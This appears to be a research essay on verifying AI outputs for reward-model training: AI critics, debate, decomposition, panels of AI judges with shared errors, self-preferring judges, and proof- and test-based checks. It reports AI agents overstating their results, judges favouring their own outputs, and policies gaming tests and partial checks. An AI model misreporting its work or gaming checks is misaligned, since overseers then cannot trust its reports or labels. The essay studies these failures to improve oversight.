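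Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found a similar divide when they gave models tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended tasks. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. This was an error of interpretation, which can occur even when the code is correct. Neither METR nor Epoch tested reward models trained on easy cases, so their results are only indirect evidence, but they give little reason to assume that the transfer is complete.

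Reward models are trained on current answers but must also judge future ones, which may differ. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate problem from generalising to new questions. A developer who verifies easy cases needs a reward model that generalises in both ways, because the policy will answer hard questions in ways that no verified example shows.

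### Helping people to judge

Another approach is to help the human verifier. An AI critic points out suspected errors, and the person checks only those. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, on the theory that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Decomposition splits a long task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

People miss errors that closer checking can reveal. Ye and colleagues cite a 2024 study of assisted review by McAleese and others, which found flaws in ChatGPT training data rated "flawless". But finding some of the missed flaws does not show how many remain.

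Decomposition can lead a verifier to reject correct work. Suppose a verifier checks a proof in 50 separate steps, catching 90% of wrong steps and wrongly rejecting 2% of right ones. A proof with one wrong step has at most a 10% chance of passing, but a correct proof passes only 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of the time. Also, some qualities don't divide into steps. Each part of a research plan can be sensible even if the plan is not worth carrying out.

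More recent work gives AI judges a more active role. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that give a verdict on the material in front of them from those that reach one through explicit checks. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) observe in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated answers need stronger judges. Checking therefore matters more for such answers. But critics, debaters and judges are often similar to the policy, so they may miss the same errors.

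Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors are independent. The table shows how often the majority of a panel is wrong if each judge is wrong 20% of the time. In the middle column, half of each judge's errors fall on cases that all the judges get wrong, and the rest are independent.

| Number of judges | No errors shared | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
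| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% | 20% |

When judges share half of their errors, adding more judges cannot bring the error rate below 10%. The remaining errors are the hardest to notice because every judge agrees on them.

A reader's comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* suggests why copies of one model share errors. A model grading an answer in effect answers the question itself and compares the results, so a second copy of the same model is likely to reach the same wrong answer and mark it correct. The same would happen if one person graded their own work on two different days.

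Models also favour their own style. In a 2025 study by Laurito and others, summarised in *AI Research Briefs*, GPT-4 chose AI-written product descriptions over human ones in 87–88% of cases and AI-written scientific abstracts in 77%. The AI-written texts may have been better, so this doesn't prove that GPT-4 judged wrongly. But AI answers are less likely to be better on harder work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own work. If a judge with GPT-4's preference decided between human and AI answers on such tasks, it could add errors in the policy's favour to the trusted set.

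A more capable judge may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes increased it. Developers also can't rely on a model's account of its own success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper. They achieved at most 15% of its gain, but according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

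Keeping human experts in charge avoids some of these problems but not the cost. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of executive decisions, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work. The one AI judge it tested reproduced biases known from earlier research. However, another group of experts would give somewhat different scores, and adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable. An assisted trusted set therefore needs a way to detect errors that the people and their assistants share.

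### Mechanical checks

For some tasks, a program that runs tests or checks a proof can supply reliable labels. Confident writing doesn't affect its results, and it applies the same rule to every answer. In a formal proof, every step is written in a language that a program such as Lean can check. A person who trusts the program doesn't have to follow the argument, but still has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim.

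With machine-checkable proofs, a developer can now produce trusted labels for mathematics that most experts could not verify by hand. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that in November 2026, physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version of an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and that the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Two days earlier, Linford (2026) had described in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's last theorem that Anthropic's new model built in 30 hours.

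Mechanical checks can also measure how often people are fooled. If 200 programs fail a hidden test and reviewers approved 60 of them, the reviewers miss about 30% of such faults. Other reviewers with the same blind spots would have missed the faults in those 60 programs too. The figure applies only to faults that the test detects, but the developer can use it as a lower bound on shared errors in at least one area.

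The main objection is that most feedback concerns qualities with no such check. Even in programming, tests cover only a sample of a program's behaviour. A program that fails on 1% of inputs has an 82% chance of passing 20 random tests, and a policy trained on those tests can learn to pass them without solving the general problem. A formal proof avoids this weakness but establishes only the property the developer stated. If a developer proves that a program never reveals a password, but the formal statement omits one way of reading the program's memory, the proof can be valid and the program still insecure.

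*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need fixed, rule-based checks as well as AI judges, but its tests of code quality needed an answer key that no rule could supply. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 sets of code, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement with the key is therefore agreement with another model. The judges and agents also all came from a single model family.

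For many tasks, a program can check only part of an answer. In medical advice, it can confirm that a cited study exists and that a dose calculation is correct, but not that the advice suits the patient. These checks give reliable labels for the parts they cover, but if the developer uses them as labels for the whole answer, the policy will learn to cite real studies and calculate correctly, whether or not its advice is good.
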